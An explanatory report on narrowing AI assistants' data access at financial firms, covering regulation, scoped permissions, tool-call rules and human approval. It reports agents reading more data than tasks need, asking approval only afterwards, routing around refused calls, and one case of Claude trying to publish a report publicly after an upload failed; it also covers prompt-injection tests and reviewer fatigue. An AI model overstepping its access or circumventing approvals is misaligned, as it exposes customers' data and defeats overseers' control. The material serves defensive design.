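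The agencies reportedly asked what limits banks place on AI systems' access and what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority. They also asked who monitors and approves an agent's actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, whether a bank could track and audit an agent's decisions, and how it would shut the agent down. The questions focused on agents in areas such as cybersecurity, so they may not have been aimed at a loan officer's assistant. But a bank that could answer them for its security agents would have much of what it needed to answer them for the assistant.

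The same report says that the agencies were still gathering information and had not begun to prescribe controls. In Europe, supervisors were more concerned with recovery from cyberattacks. The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled threats. One of the report's sources said supervisors were also asking euro zone banks to map how they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. UK authorities intended to work with the industry instead of introducing new requirements.

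State examiners may begin by asking where a bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that if the bank answers "nowhere", examiners could still ask for lists of its software, suppliers and approved tools, and for evidence of recent changes to its platforms. One reason is that a supplier's routine update can introduce an assistant, which might be able to search everything its users can open before anyone at the bank has assessed it.

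On 3 December, New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry into how firms deploy AI agents in financial services and what controls they have. Hill (2026) describes it as exploratory and reports that the department may pursue new consumer safeguards. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, had already spoken in June about maintaining long-standing consumer protections as AI adoption increases. Agentic commerce is the use of software that shops or pays on a customer's behalf, so staff assistants may be a secondary concern, although the inquiry's question about controls is broad enough to include them.

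### The case of the medical note

Suppose the assistant that drafts Mrs Okafor's letter about her car repair also reads the medical note on her old neck injury. The handler is allowed to open the note, the letter doesn't mention the injury, and nobody outside the insurer sees the note.

If the insurer is in the EU, the GDPR's minimisation principle applies as soon as the assistant retrieves the note. The purpose was to explain a delayed repair, which did not require the note. The handler's permission to open it does not change this, because the principle limits processing to what the purpose requires. If the assistant normally searches this broadly, the insurer may also have breached its duty to limit processing by default.

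The note is also health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. An insurer needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent or the need to handle a legal claim. The old injury claim may have given the insurer a ground for keeping the note, but that ground seems unlikely to extend to a letter about a car.

It is less clear whether the insurer must report the incident. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorized disclosure or access. At Intesa Sanpaolo, an employee made thousands of look-ups that his login permitted but that he had no business reason to make, and these led to a breach report and a fine. One accidental reading by an assistant is much less serious. Even if it counted as a breach, the insurer would not have to notify the regulator if it was unlikely to put Mrs Okafor at risk.

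An insurer in New York would be in a stronger position. Part 500 limits the handler's access to what her job requires, which may well include medical notes, since she also handles injury claims. The insurer must monitor authorized users for unauthorized access, but it could argue that this access was authorized. An examiner might ask about the assistant because of the NAIC's bulletin and Supplement, but neither makes the reading itself a violation.

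Several other rules do not apply to the reading, but a small change in the facts could bring them in.

| Rule | Why it does not apply | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Motor claims are not on the high-risk list | The insurer uses the system to price health or life policies after the duties begin in December 2027 |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | It does not cover motor insurers | A health insurer's assistant reads the note; HIPAA generally limits use to the minimum necessary |
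| Regulation S-P and FINRA's rules | They cover securities firms | An adviser's assistant reads a medical detail in a client's file |
| SR 26-2 and the OCC framework | Neither covers insurers, and neither is binding | A bank's assistant reads it; the OCC framework could then guide an examiner, but SR 26-2 would still exclude the assistant |
| UK senior managers regime | One stray reading does not show that an executive failed to take reasonable steps | An executive at a UK insurer learns of a pattern of such readings and does nothing |

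The American position would change most if the assistant then copied the note into its email to the garage. State privacy rules for insurers generally require a customer's authorization before the insurer discloses health information, with exceptions for work such as handling claims. A garage doesn't need to know about a neck injury to confirm a repair date, so the exception would be hard to use. In the EU, the insurer would have disclosed health data to an outsider and would find it much harder to argue that there was no breach to report.

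## Can an assistant's access be narrowed to the task?

The GDPR gives an insurer a reason to keep Mrs Okafor's medical note away from an assistant that is writing about her car, but it leaves the method to the insurer. Researchers have proposed limits on the assistant in addition to the handler's own permissions. These limits could apply when the assistant receives the task, at each tool call, in the data system, or to the arguments of a call. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and much of it concerns attacks, which are only part of the problem.

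### A session for one task

A scoped session is a period of access that the firm limits in advance to one task, a set of data and a time. The token exchange behind delegated access has no step that compares what the assistant requests with what the user typed. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, propose adding one. In their design, which comes from the technology company Cisco, the handler's request would go through these steps:

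1. The handler types her request into software that the sign-in service trusts. The software keeps her exact words and passes them to the assistant.
2. The assistant works out which tools it needs and requests permission to use them.
3. The sign-in service receives this request together with the handler's words. A second language model compares the two, one tool at a time.
4. The service issues a short-lived token for the tools that the second model judged suitable.
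5. The permissions end with the task.

To test the comparison, El Helou and colleagues had GPT-4o write tasks that required one, two or three tools from 12 public collections. Each task described a realistic goal without asking for the tools outright. The researchers then mixed in requests for unsuitable tools and used GPT-4o to judge all the requests.

| Tools the task needs | Share of suitable tools approved | Share of approved tools that were suitable |
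|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 57% | 81% |

A task that needs more tools is more likely to be blocked by a wrongful refusal, because an assistant may fail if it lacks even one of them. For tasks needing three tools, the rate of wrongful refusal reached 78%, about what one would expect from three separate decisions that each have a 57% chance of being right. A claims handler would run into this problem quickly, since the repair letter needs a claim look-up and a letter search, and emailing the garage needs a third tool.

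The wording of the task also mattered. The same model approved 86% of the suitable tools on a public set of three-tool tasks, most of which listed the actions one by one. Staff seldom list actions that way, and a request such as "Write to Mrs Okafor about the delayed repair" doesn't mention a tool.

A simpler matcher, which compared tool descriptions by closeness of meaning, almost never approved an unsuitable tool, but it refused 45% of the suitable ones, even in tasks that needed only one tool. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better than either, but there would still be a trade-off between approving unsuitable tools and refusing suitable ones.

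A more basic limitation is that these permissions cover tools, not records. A token for the claim look-up would still open all 12,000 files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary permission label such as "files.read" leaves out not only the purpose but also the relevant documents, the permitted recipients and an expiry when the task is complete. It uses the term "authorization envelope" for a record that sets such limits. For the repair letter, an envelope might contain:

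```
operations:  read claim, read letters, save draft
claim:       M-20718
fields:      name, address, delay_reason, new_date
letters:     2026-09-01 to 2026-09-30
send to:     nobody
expires:     when the draft is saved, or after 15 minutes
```

A common format for such limits may be coming. An early IETF draft, *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), aims to bind tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes. *Authorization Architectures* argues that the unresolved problem is how to turn an instruction such as "summarize and send the report" into limits that a system can enforce, rather than how to format those limits.

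Some tasks don't fit a fixed list of limits. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, distinguishes permission to use a bank's transfer function from permission to transfer $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same design, gives the example of an instruction to move a quarter of one account's balance to another bank. Nobody can write the amount into a token beforehand, because it depends on a balance the agent hasn't read yet. Under PAuth, the instruction authorizes only the operations that follow from it, and no permission remains afterwards. This suits payments better than research, because it is fairly clear which transfer an instruction calls for, but much less clear which old letters the agent needs to read to write a new one.

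### Rules at each tool call

A session fixes the limits at the start, while a rule at the tool call can look at exactly what the assistant is about to request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. It can also specify what happens after a refusal: the agent stops, the user decides, or the agent receives an error message and tries something else. In simplified form, the rules for the repair letter could be:

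```
allow get_claim
  when claim_id == "M-20718"
  and fields in [name, address, delay_reason, new_date]
  otherwise return "Outside this task"

allow get_letters
  when claim_id == "M-20718" and from >= "2026-09-01"
  otherwise return "Outside this task"
```

The checker blocks any call that matches no rule, so it would stop both broad calls in the earlier example. It is an ordinary program that compares names and values, so text planted in a repair estimate does not affect the comparison.

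However, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. As results come in, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones refused. The change takes effect at once unless it would permit such a call, in which case it needs approval, which a firm can leave to a person or an automatic setting. If the field for the delay's reason were blank, for example, the model could propose letting the agent read the garage's latest message, and that change would need approval.

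Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with it. On a second test, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, according to the paper. These results assume a careless approver who accepts every change. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened access, so there was little to review.

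These figures are weak evidence about over-reading, because in AgentDojo the researchers always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools so that the agent could gather information. An insurer that copied this setting and classed claim look-ups as harmless would stop a fraudulent payment but let the assistant read Mrs Okafor's whole history. The rule language can limit reading, but the test doesn't show how well a model would write such limits. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that an ambiguous request may produce overly permissive rules.

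*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the updates rely on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver partly addresses this problem, since a deceived model cannot widen the rules unnoticed, but the protection then depends on the judgment of whoever approves the change.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, also check each call, but their system, SEAgent, takes account of where the data has been. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which centrally set rules bind every agent. The firm labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are personal or untrustworthy. A SEAgent rule has three parts:

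- a goal, which is to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user
- a path, such as any tool followed at some point by the email tool
- conditions on the labels of the tools along that path

One of the published rules blocks an email if the agent has already read highly sensitive personal data in the same round of work. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent blocks it.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in AgentDojo or in a second set of simulated attacks. Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary tasks to see how often SEAgent would wrongly flag them. It flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of the longer ones, which amounted to only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "untrusted", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. Insurers routinely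 update claims after reading repair estimates, but they couldn't safely label those estimates as trusted, because they come from outside and are an obvious place to plant instructions.

SEAgent also includes a memory component that selects what to carry over between requests. With it switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, and from 74% to 50% in two-tool tasks. Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest.

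SEAgent's designers assume that agents exceed their task only when someone attacks them, but in the PrivacyPeek results, agents read more data than the task required in up to half of the tasks, with no attacker present. In a claims department, the email rule would not stop the assistant from reading the medical note for a letter, but it would later block the email to the garage, even if the email contained only the new repair date.

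### Limits on the data itself

A firm can also enforce the limits in the database. Row rules determine which records a request can return, and field rules determine which fields of those records it can return. If the database releases only four fields for a repair letter, the assistant can get only those four however it phrases its query, even if it uses an asterisk to request every field.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that restricting an agent's access to resources is easier than restricting everything it might do. The limits it describes can follow the relationships between records, so access to one claim could include that claim's letters but exclude the customer's other claims. Limits can also depend on conditions such as region.

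*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal version. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, and a list X of forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent passes work to another, their scopes combine like this:

```
combined scope = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition from either scope still applies. If the claims assistant handed the letters to a summarizing agent that normally reads medical reports, that agent could not open those reports for this task. The forbidden combinations cover actions that are each acceptable alone, such as reading bank details and sending an outside email. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the system keeps a session history to catch them. The protection depends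 on how finely the firm divides its actions. If "send message" covers both internal notes and outside emails, a rule cannot permit one and forbid the other.

Access can also depend on a stated purpose. The insurer attaches permitted purposes to each kind of data, each request includes a purpose, and the database checks whether it is permitted. Medical notes might be available for "injury assessment" but not for "repair correspondence". This method comes closest to the GDPR's test, but it fails if the purposes are too broad. Kochar and colleagues observe that companies tend to use broad ones, such as "improving services". If the insurer's only purpose were "claims handling", the notes on the neck injury would still be available. The assistant should not choose the purpose, because it could pick the wrong one as easily as it picks the wrong tool. The claims software could set the purpose from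 the screen or form the handler is using.

Another option is to remove identifying details from a record before the model receives it. For the repair letter, the software could replace Mrs Okafor's name and address with placeholders and restore them in the finished draft. The model would then need only the reason for the delay and the new date.

Removing data from free text depends on a detector that recognizes what to remove. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, tested a pattern-based detector on the text that agents send to tools. It found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a program that recognizes names raised this to 73.9%. The detector raised a false alarm in four of 20 harmless scenarios. Claim notes are unlikely to be easier to screen, because they contain abbreviations and typing errors.

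Even if every name were removed, the text would still mention the neck injury, and the assistant could still link it to her because it had looked up the record by her customer number. Restricting access in one place also leaves other places open. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that leaks from document stores, context, logs and tool outputs each need their own remedy. For example, restricting a field in the claims table does not protect the same medical detail in a scanned letter that the search index covers.

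### Trimming what the assistant sends

Li and Xu's own system, ToolMinimize, edits the data that leaves the assistant. In their example, a user asks about the weather near her cancer specialist, and the assistant's call to the weather service includes the hospital's full name and address. ToolMinimize intercepts the call and changes the location to "New York, NY". Depending on the field, it can delete a value, make it less specific, shorten it or replace it with a dummy value.

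They score each call by adding up the sensitive items in it:

```
privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)
```

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a program on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside service with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The hospital's name, street address and postcode score 4, 3 and 3, so the original call scores 10 and the rewritten one scores 0.

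Without protection, the average call contained 5.88 sensitive items, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. These counts come from simulated agents in scenarios that Li and Xu chose for their private content, so ordinary office work would produce fewer. They compared several remedies on 60 of the scenarios:

| Remedy | Reduction in privacy cost | Scenarios with valid arguments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
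| Privacy instructions (best of three) | 33.2% | 100% |
| Detecting and redacting personal identifiers | 27.6% | 100% |
| PrivacyChecker, which blocks calls with highly sensitive data | 73.2% | 3% |
| PrivacyChecker, blocking only health and financial data | 63.9% | 37% |
| ToolMinimize | 73.6% | 100% |

On 307 calls from three real models, ToolMinimize reduced data exposure by 81% to 92%. These reductions cover only the items it detected, and anything it missed was sent unchanged.

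The gap between 100% and 3% overstates ToolMinimize's advantage. PrivacyChecker blocks any call that sends highly sensitive data to an outside tool, and 97% of the scenarios contained such data, so it was bound to score 3%. ToolMinimize's 100% means only that the rewritten arguments had the right format and kept the fields listed as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios to completion on mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four did not, because they needed directions and ToolMinimize had removed the address. On 50 scenarios in the style of another research group's test, only 60% kept valid arguments.

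ToolMinimize would make almost no difference for the repair letter, because the broad look-up sends only a customer number and an asterisk, and the concern is the 240 field values it returns. The tool could help with the email to the garage, but the standard version treats the body of an email as necessary and doesn't change it. An optional extension has GPT-4o judge each sensitive item in the text, which takes about 0.8 seconds per call. In the tests, the extension removed all the unnecessary data it found from 14 emails. It could therefore remove the neck injury from the email before it is sent, but the assistant would already have read about it.

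### The repair letter under each design

Nobody has run the repair letter through these systems. The table sets out what should follow from how each one works.

| Design | Stops | Lets through | Could refuse or remove wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session limited to certain tools | Unrelated tools, such as payments | All four claims and all 46 letters | The letter search, if the matching model doesn't see why the task needs it |
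| Session or call rules that name the claim, fields and dates | Both broad calls | Irrelevant details inside the September letters | The garage's message, when the reason for the delay is blank |
| SEAgent's email rule | The email to the garage, once the assistant has read the claim record | Both broad calls | The same email when it contains only the new date |
| Field and purpose limits | Medical notes and bank details | Repair details from earlier claims, unless a row rule excludes them | A medical detail that Mrs Okafor has asked about herself |
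| Removal of identifying details | The names and account numbers it recognizes | The neck injury | The garage's name, if the detector takes it for a customer's |
| ToolMinimize with its extension | The neck injury and bank details in the email | Everything the look-ups return | A registration number that the garage needs to find the car |

### Who decides what the task needs?

The rules that stop both broad calls work because whoever wrote them already knew the right answer. But the handler supplied only eight words, so either a model has to turn them into limits or the firm has to apply limits it set beforehand.

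When a model decides what access a task needs, it can allow too little or too much. GPT-4o refused tools that tasks needed and approved others that they didn't. Newer models have the same problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research in which leading models made both kinds of mistake. One of the projects it reviews, *FORTIS* (2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them to choose the least privilege. The review describes the excess privilege they chose as substantial. It also reports that an Anthropic classifier, meant to spare users some permission prompts, missed 17% of 52 overeager actions.

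Stricter instructions tend to make assistants grant fewer needless permissions, but also fewer legitimate ones. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examined agents that operate phone apps and answer permission requests. A prompt that made them check whether each permission was strictly necessary nearly eliminated needless grants but also substantially reduced legitimate ones. A milder prompt preserved most legitimate grants for two of the four models named and reduced them for the other two.

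Better training may help narrow access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to set permissions when it hands parts of a job to other agents. In a case about a disputed land boundary, one agent read the satellite images, another the survey measurements and a third the legal description. The trained model gave each agent fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and the job still succeeded. But this is a single case with neatly separated files, whereas one letter in an insurance claim file may discuss both the damage to a car and the driver's neck injury.

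Even a better model couldn't predict every need, because some appear only during the work. Nobody can tell from the handler's eight-word request that the field for the delay's reason is blank. Agents over-explore databases partly because they lack information about where the data is, and a model that sets the limits in advance lacks it too.

Fixed rules avoid the guesswork but block useful work, as PrivacyChecker and SEAgent's email rule do. Fixed rules also need upkeep, since someone has to label each new tool and list the fields for each new kind of letter.

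A claims department could have software set some of the limits and leave the rest to a model. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes limits on what an agent may do from limits on the resources it may use, and proposes turning written instructions into structured permissions that people can review. The claim open on the handler's screen sets a resource limit that needs no interpretation, so the software could attach the claim number to every request the assistant makes. For common jobs such as repair letters, claims staff could agree once on the fields the assistant may read and test that list on old files. A model would have to judge only what else to read within that claim, and at worst it would read more about the claim than it needed. In the worked example, the claim number alone would exclude 180 of the 240 field values, along with the old injury and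 the past settlement. A financial adviser's assistant could likewise take the client's number from the calendar entry for the meeting.

This arrangement works for tasks about one customer. If the handler asks whether the same garage has delayed other people's cars, the assistant needs data from many claims, so the claim on her screen can't be used to limit its access. The assistant then has to refuse, or someone has to approve a wider search.

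## When does human approval help?

When a task needs more data than the assistant's limits allow, a firm can add an approval step, where the assistant must wait for a person to accept or refuse an action. How well this protects customers depends on what the reviewer can see, how many requests she must handle, and whether the assistant could get the same data without asking her.

### Four points at which to ask

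A firm can place the approval step at different points in a task:

- The plan: before a financial adviser's assistant prepares an annual review, it lists the sources it intends to use, and the adviser crosses out her private emails with the client's relatives.
- Each call: a claims handler accepts or refuses every look-up for the repair letter, including the harmless one that lists the field names.
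- Risky calls only: a loan officer's assistant reads the current applicant's file freely, but waits for approval before it opens another applicant's file or sends anything outside the bank.
- The finished work: an underwriter reads the assistant's summary of a life insurance application before relying on it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the impact of the action. Low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions, such as a financial transfer, generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

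Only the other three checks can prevent over-access, because reviewing the finished work comes too late. The software, not the assistant, should decide when to pause, because agents that overstepped in the AuthorizationBench tests often asked the user only afterwards.

### What the reviewer needs to see

To judge a request for data, a reviewer has to know which records and fields the assistant wants, for what purpose, and who will receive them. A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to use Claims Search?" contains none of this. For the broad version of the repair letter, a more useful prompt would be:

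```
Request:    "Write to Mrs Okafor about the delayed repair"
Records:    4 claims (the claim on your screen and 3 earlier ones)
Fields:     all 60, including medical notes and bank details
Dates:      no limit
Purpose:    repair correspondence
Recipient:  the assistant; nothing leaves the insurer
```

The handler could see at once that three of the claims are unrelated to the repair. The approval prompt lists the fields but not their contents, because showing the contents would expose the medical notes. The software can count the matching records before releasing any.

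The software, not the assistant, should supply the handler's own words and the actual arguments of the call. An assistant that wrote its own justification could persuade a human reviewer that an unnecessary search was reasonable. The AI developer Anthropic guards against a similar risk in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

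Some requests, such as an email to the garage, look harmless until the reviewer knows that the assistant has just read Mrs Okafor's bank details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of four approval screens in which 80 volunteers made a total of 960 decisions. The simplest screen left out the call's arguments, the relevant policy and the history. Another added only the arguments. The two most detailed screens contained identical facts, but one listed earlier steps in time order while the other linked them to their combined consequence. For the garage email, the linked version would put "has read bank details" next to "will send to an outside address".

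Users of coding agents have trouble seeing what their agents read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs and changes to files, and were less sure how agents used data in the background. The researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended, and let users refuse one action without rejecting the whole approach. The handler could then refuse access to the three old claims and still let the assistant read the current one.

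### How well do people judge requests?

Users seem to pay closer attention to plans than to single tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. Users probably rejected some plans for being a poor way to write the program, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they caught.

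In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions, once visible, by as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that the moment called for judgment.

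An adviser who agrees a list of sources in advance may prevent some unnecessary reading, but she probably won't notice every departure from the list. A plan also can't cover needs that appear during the work, such as when the assistant finds a blank field and checks the garage's latest message.

Checks in the middle of a task can help users avoid repeating work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. The researchers placed the checks where they expected them to save the most time. 81% of participants preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study did not test whether intermediate checks reduce how often agents access more data than they need.

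The figures for approving individual tool calls are less encouraging. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Both figures come from coding rather than work with customer records. They don't prove that users were careless, because most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester received one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of the genuine one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

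This was Anthropic's own study, published to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. A claims handler knows her customer and may take more care. But a query for one customer's full history does not look dangerous in the way that a command to delete a database does.

People also find it hard to judge how much data a task needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a study in which 205 people in the United States were asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with the assistant's tools. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

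No participant gave the right permission for every item, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90% of the items. 97% of participants shared some unnecessary data, and 91.1% withheld some data the task required. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they believed the items were necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they recognized that the items were unnecessary.

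Participants were more cautious about money, choosing "always share" in 22.2% of decisions about finance, compared with 55.6% for entertainment. But their caution also led to refusals that would have stopped the task, such as withholding a required US Social Security number about 46% of the time.

The study's participants made choices about their own data in imagined situations, whereas a handler decides about Mrs Okafor's data, knows more about claims, and is harmed less if too much is shared. Still, the study shows why it is hard to tell from a prompt whether the assistant needs the data, even right after reading a warning.

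The researchers also trained a model to predict each person's choices, and it was right 85.1% of the time. A firm could use such a model to prompt users less often. But it predicts what people would allow, not what the task needs, so it would also learn their habit of sharing too much.

Asking users to write rules in advance did not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three methods over the same simulated day of agent actions: approving every action, letting a model handle some of them, and setting four rules beforehand. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. This is a reason for a claims department to write and test its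 rules centrally rather than leave them to each handler.

People reviewing finished work are more likely to catch a fault if it is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Over-access, where an assistant accesses more data than its task requires, is usually silent too, because it may not show in the finished work, such as a letter.

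### Why more prompts can stop less

A simple model helps to compare approval rules:

```
share of improper actions stopped =
    share sent for approval × share that reviewers catch
```

If a firm sends 80% of improper actions for approval and its reviewers catch half of those, it stops 40% of all improper actions. Reviewers approve another 40%, and the remaining 20% go ahead without review.

The firm could try to raise the 80% by asking about more calls. But most of the additional prompts would concern proper actions, and a reviewer who has accepted dozens of them is likely to pay less attention to the next. The invented figures below show how the total can fall:

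| Approval rule | Improper actions sent | Share reviewers catch | Improper actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few kinds of risky call | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Most calls that touch customer data | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Every call | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A handler could reach the point of fatigue within a day. If she writes 20 letters and the assistant makes three calls for each, she would have to approve 60 calls. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. At the later rate, a handler who reviewed every improper call would stop about 5% of them. If the assistant sent her only half of the improper calls, and few enough prompts overall to keep her at the early rate, she would stop 8.5%. Both results are too poor for an insurer to rely on prompts of this kind as its main protection.

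Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. In one version, the hypothetical reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly. Her reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further request, until she caught only 20% of dangerous actions. When she reviewed every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when she reviewed only the 64% of actions selected by a risk score.

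Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so a bank cannot use the simulation to find its ideal number of prompts. The simulation does illustrate how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In another simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions and a rule that sent 88% of them for approval, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the rule sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

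Users who get too many prompts may also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A handler who clicked a similar button for claim look-ups could remove the check for all 12,000 files. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

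It therefore makes sense to limit the assistant's access first and require approval only for exceptions. A claims assistant limited to the open claim would need approval only to access anything else.

A model could also review the calls before any person does. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But it was built for coding, and its standard settings let the agent read and search files without any check because those actions change nothing. If an insurer copied these settings for claim look-ups, no improper look-ups would be sent for review.

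### Other routes to the same data

An approval rule means little if the assistant can achieve the same result alone. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, offer a way to check for this. They look at an outcome, such as a payment reaching a client, and work out the smallest group of people and programs that could bring it about. They compare three versions of a bank:

- The case handler has no access to payments, so nobody in the system can pay the client.
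- The case handler can pay the client alone.
- The case handler can only request a payment, and a separate payment reviewer has to approve it.

The approval rule in the third bank works only if it covers every way of making the payment. If the case handler could also pay through an older program outside the approval system, one person could again make the payment alone.

The researchers applied this test to three coding agents in 13 configurations, with 599 possible outcomes. OpenCode has a planning mode that blocks its ordinary tool for editing files, but the agent could still change files by running commands. Without the user, it could achieve all the same outcomes in planning mode as in its normal mode. In Codex's approval mode, 279 of the 597 outcomes the agent could achieve required the user's participation. It could bring about the other 318 alone.

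A claims system could easily have the same weakness, since a medical detail in the claims database may also be in a scanned letter. If the handler refuses the database call, the assistant's next search could inadvertently bypass her decision by returning the letter.

Agents look for alternatives when something fails. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude could not upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. An insurer should therefore attach the approval rule to the medical information wherever it is stored, or remove the other routes to it.

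A second agent is a safeguard only if the first cannot proceed without it. If an insurer gives a summarizing agent the same access as the claims assistant, either can read the medical report alone.

AuthorityLens measures what a system makes possible, not how often it happens. It counts a reviewer as a separate participant even if she accepts everything without reading it. A firm still has to find out how many improper requests its reviewers catch, for example by mixing in a few test requests that they should refuse.

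### May users approve their own assistant's requests?

The user is often the best person to catch the assistant's errors. A claims handler knows which claim she meant and why she is writing, while a colleague would have to work this out from the prompt. But her approval is no safeguard when she is the one misusing the data. If the Intesa Sanpaolo employee who looked up politicians' accounts had used an assistant, and the bank had required his approval for each search, he would have given it.

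| What went wrong | The user approves | A second person approves |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searches too broadly | Can catch it, if the prompt shows records and fields | Can catch it, but needs to see the original request |
| The user wants data for private reasons | No protection | Can catch it, if the user must give a reason that someone can verify |
| A planted instruction causes the search | Can catch it, if she notices that she didn't ask for this | Can catch it, if the prompt shows that the user didn't ask for it |

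Financial firms have long required one employee to enter a payment and another to release it, so neither can send the money alone. Chen, Jing and colleagues trace the general principle, called separation of duty, to computer security research from 1987. The security guidelines for US banks already require them to consider dual control.

Approval by a second person works well for payments partly because the approver can check the amount and payee against an invoice or a claim settlement. A look-up has no such document, and there are far more look-ups than payments. If a supervisor had to approve every file that 50 handlers' assistants opened, she would soon be accepting requests without reading them.

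Second-person approval is more practical for a short list of unusual requests:

- a search across many customers, such as one for other cars that the same garage has delayed
- a file outside the user's own branch, region or caseload
- the records of a colleague, a politician or another well-known person
- an export of customer data, or a message that sends sensitive data outside the firm

At Intesa, a rule requiring a second person to approve look-ups of other branches' customers would have covered thousands of the employee's requests. The reviewer should have questioned how many there were, even if each one looked plausible. The reviewer would also have needed evidence of a reason, such as a customer's request for an appointment.

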